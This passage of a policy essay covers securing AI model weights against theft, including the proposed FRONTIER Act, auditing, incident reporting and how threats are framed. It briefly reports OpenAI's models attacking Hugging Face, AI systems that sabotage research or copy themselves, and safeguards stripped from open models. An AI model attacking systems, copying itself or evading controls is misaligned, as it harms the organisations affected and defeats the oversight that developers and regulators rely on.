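The kind of small disaster Alexander described may have come soon afterwards. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The chairmen called this an early warning. Alexander had predicted that governments would respond by seeking a general ban on open weights, but the chairmen instead recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

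That might protect agencies from a model with hidden flaws, but it would not stop an attacker abroad from downloading the same weights. Amodei had made this objection in July. A rule based on a model's capabilities would cover the danger to the banks better than one based on its origin.

The chairmen also wanted the United States to build its own open-weight models, having found that it lacked a competitive alternative at the price businesses would pay. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) lists this among the investigation's questions. Supporters of open models had feared that talk of Chinese theft would be used against them, but the chairmen used it to argue for helping American developers release more weights. Mowshowitz had warned in July that public money for such models would make safety worse. If an American developer released a model as good at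 hacking as Zhipu's, criminals could remove its safeguards just as cheaply.

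## Ways to protect models while limiting these effects

Keeping Chinese models out of sensitive American systems does not prevent model theft. A security rule covering every advanced model, regardless of who built it or who might steal it, would address theft more directly and give China less reason to see the rule as an attack.

### Ordinary rules for guarding weights

Futerman would protect model weights through normal politics. He wants to avoid a declared emergency, in which the security establishment takes over and makes decisions in secret, and people who worry about safety lose influence.

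Legislators could pass an ordinary law that sets a minimum standard for guarding the weights of any sufficiently capable model. Inspectors would test the defenses, and companies that failed would pay fines. The inspectors would have no say over a company's customers or releases, so protecting models would be less likely to lead to state control of them. A common standard would also keep companies from gaining an advantage by spending less on security than their competitors.

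The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains a mild version of this. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they secure any weights they haven't released. If a developer had good reason to believe that someone had accessed, altered or copied a frontier model's weights without permission, it would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, whether the person responsible was a Chinese spy, a criminal or an employee. The same deadline would apply if a developer lost control of a model.

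The bill leaves the security level to Commerce, which would write minimum requirements within 180 days, and these could be strict or weak. A civilian regulator could probably check whether a lab meets SL3, RAND's level for stopping criminals and insiders. It would struggle to judge whether a lab could keep out a leading intelligence agency, because most attacks of that kind never become public. Strong defenses also slow research, whoever requires them.

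### Weighing theft as a risk

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer the language of risk to that of threat. They expect risk management to produce policies that last longer and leave more room for cooperation between countries.

Suppose a lab is deciding whether to bar most of its safety researchers from seeing how it trained a new model. If a leak would mean national defeat, the lab should bar them. Otherwise, it has to weigh how likely a leak is and how much harm it would do against how many flaws the researchers would miss without access. It might then restrict access to the weights but let the researchers read the training records.

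The FRONTIER Act would write this approach into law. It would judge a developer's precautions by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. But nobody has good estimates of these benefits and risks. Past thefts are a poor guide to future ones because thieves adapt to defenses, and a company can defend weak protection by promising enormous benefits. Risk management works only if someone other than the company checks the estimates.

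### Helping several companies at once

One of the main arguments for merging AI companies into a single national project is that it would better protect models from theft. The government could weaken that argument by offering intelligence about attackers, help with vetting staff, and tested designs for secure data centers to every developer that met published conditions. Forethought adds that research breakthroughs could make strong security cheaper, so that more companies could afford it.

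President Trump's June executive order created a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity that works with industry voluntarily, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). It is a partial precedent for a similar body that could circulate warnings about attempts to steal model weights.

Companies might hesitate to set up such a scheme on their own. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI that month, after the heads of several labs endorsed slower development. The customers allege that the companies broke antitrust law by coordinating. A lawsuit over sharing information about spies would be much weaker than one over agreeing to slow down, but a law that expressly allowed such sharing would remove the doubt.

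The obvious drawback of government help is that it spends public money on some of the world's richest companies. If every lab used the same design, a spy who found a flaw in it could exploit it at all of them. Officials who provide help can also ask for favors in return. Congress could limit this by setting the conditions in advance, such as an annual inspection and prompt reports of break-ins, and by forbidding agencies to withhold help from a company that refuses a military contract.

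Shared security would not remove the incentive to race, and might strengthen it by letting the winner keep its model.

### Dividing control

Leicht expects national security officials to gain power over AI whatever anyone says, so he proposes giving civilian agencies, Congress and independent experts a share of that power. He thinks people who fear dangerous AI and people who want faster progress could both support this, since neither group trusts the security agencies to handle AI well.

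He begins with civilian agencies, whose involvement would limit both secrecy and military control. Once important information is classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they have the knowledge and clearances to make decisions, and outsiders can't check this claim. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells offer some support for this concern with their finding that American departments talked about AI differently depending on their mandate and structure. The choice of agency may therefore affect whether officials treat AI as a risk or as an enemy's weapon.

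In October, Trump chose the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The heads of two civilian agencies, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, serve under him as vice chairs, along with a Pentagon official, according to Lau and colleagues' *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Congress could make civilian AI work more stable by establishing it in law. A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would create an AI center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency. But civilian control doesn't guarantee openness. CAISI, the existing testing office, was already part of the civilian Commerce Department when the administration told it to stop publishing.

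Outside evaluators would weaken the claim that only the government has the expertise to test models. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the independent groups METR and Redwood Research examined what had gone wrong. Leicht thinks many people would have been much more worried if an ill-equipped intelligence agency had investigated instead. If such groups grow quickly enough to test models better than the NSA can, officials will find it harder to justify moving the work there.

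Amodei and Altman promised in September to give outside evaluators access to their companies' systems. The FRONTIER Act would require outside assessments of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each developer would hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department and give the verifier access to its unredacted records. The verifier would report at least every six months, and the developer would publish each report with sensitive details removed.

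Companies would bear the expense, and industry critics objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Spies could also target evaluators who hold a lab's secrets, so the bill lets companies impose security rules on evaluators. Each developer would choose and pay its own verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. The Commerce Department would have to write rules against conflicts of interest and could revoke licenses, but the bill would also shield verifiers from almost all lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe.

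Leicht also wants a body to investigate AI incidents. The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after a plane crash but can't regulate airlines. A similar board for AI could tell the public and Congress what happened, so they wouldn't have to rely on an intelligence agency's account. It would fail if its findings stayed secret or nobody acted on them.

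The Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents. But it is looking for violations of consumer protection law, so the companies have reason to volunteer as little as possible. The FRONTIER Act would set up incident reporting but no independent investigator. The Commerce Department would give Congress and the president only anonymous, combined information from the reports once a year, starting by 2028.

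Whistleblower protection would limit the harm from secrecy. Lau and colleagues write that in September the New York Times described how OpenAI employees had warned that the company supervised its model tests poorly, and how executives had dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. Employees in that position need somewhere to report their concerns and some assurance that they will keep their jobs. Protection can also shield people who leak secrets for other reasons, so a law might cover reports to designated officials but not publication of a lab's methods.

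The FRONTIER Act would let anyone confidentially report an incident to Commerce, but *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that nothing in it would stop a company from firing an employee who did. The sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have protected workers across the industry.

### What the FRONTIER Act would change

Leicht called the FRONTIER Act the best idea in the current Congress and wanted legislators to pass something soon, even if imperfect. He argued that when Congress acts late or in reaction to events, it often gives the executive more power, as it did with the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

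The bill's emergency powers affect state control most directly. Only the commerce secretary could suspend a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, and no official, including the president, could restrict a developer on that ground in any other way. This procedure differs sharply from the one the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June.

| | The June letter to Anthropic | An emergency order under the bill |
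|---|---|---|
| Warning | 90 minutes, by one account | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close |
| Duration | Until Commerce lifted it, after 18 days | Up to 45 days at first, then 90 days at a time |
| Congress | Members had to ask for the factual basis | Committees receive the order within three days |
| Publication | A private letter | Commerce publishes final orders, with redactions |

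These limits apply only when officials act because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and Lutnick's June letter warned about foreign military intelligence. Officials who gave espionage as their reason could probably still use export law. A developer could sue, but would have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was the real reason. The security framing could therefore let officials avoid a law meant to restrain them.

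The bill would also create a new power. The first order could rest on a preliminary judgment, and courts couldn't review it until Commerce issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. Anyone who deliberately violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. People who fear state control would gain written rules, but the power would be stronger than the improvised one it replaced.

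Much would depend on a new under secretary for AI security, appointed by the commerce secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the bill establishes the office only in a single line of its definitions, although the under secretary would have to write most of the regulations within 180 days. If the office did its job badly, states could do little to compensate, because the bill would bar them from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. California passed its own laws on certifying AI evaluators and registering auditors in September.

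Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and it was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). By September 17, House committees had approved eleven AI bills, but none had reached the floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November. Unless the outgoing Congress passes the bill before January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The new majority's plans for AI are unclear, according to Lau and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

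### Arguing without a single enemy

Even without a new law, advocates of lab security could also name criminals, insiders and misbehaving AI systems as threats alongside foreign states. That would match the known cases better than warning about China alone, and it would give Chinese-born researchers less reason to feel like suspects.

But leaving states off the list of threats would be a mistake. RAND defines its two highest security levels by the state attackers they should stop, so an advocate who mentions only criminals has trouble explaining why a lab needs more than SL3. The need to defend against AI systems that sabotage research or copy themselves justifies some of the stronger measures, but not all. An honest list would include China without suggesting that America needs to dominate it.

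Advocates could also support the same protections in every country. A criminal who steals a model from a Chinese lab can use it to attack an American hospital, so Americans benefit when Chinese labs guard their weights. This would make no difference to the many Chinese models that anyone can download. Some American politicians would call it helping the enemy, and American spies would find it harder to see what a well-guarded Chinese lab was building.

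The main objection to neutral wording is that officials respond to rivals, so it may not win any security. Events in the fall of 2026 lend this some support. On October 29 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a Chinese intelligence asset had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Less than three weeks later, the Commerce Department issued a new rule on advanced AI chips, and members of both parties were soon pushing for stricter export controls in the annual defense bill, according to Lau and colleagues. In September, by contrast, Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Commerce Department could issue its rule without a vote and the argument over chip sales had already been going on for a year.

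Neutral wording has had some success too. The FRONTIER Act's rules on stolen weights apply regardless of the thief's nationality, and the bill attracted sponsors from both parties. One sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, promised in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that it would protect Americans from catastrophe and keep the United States the world leader in AI. Politicians can appeal to national rivalry when promoting a bill, without advocates writing it into the rules.

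That may be enough for inspections and incident reports, which cost the government little. A national effort to reach SL5 would need public money and help from intelligence agencies, and Congress is unlikely to fund it without being told which states the effort is meant to stop.
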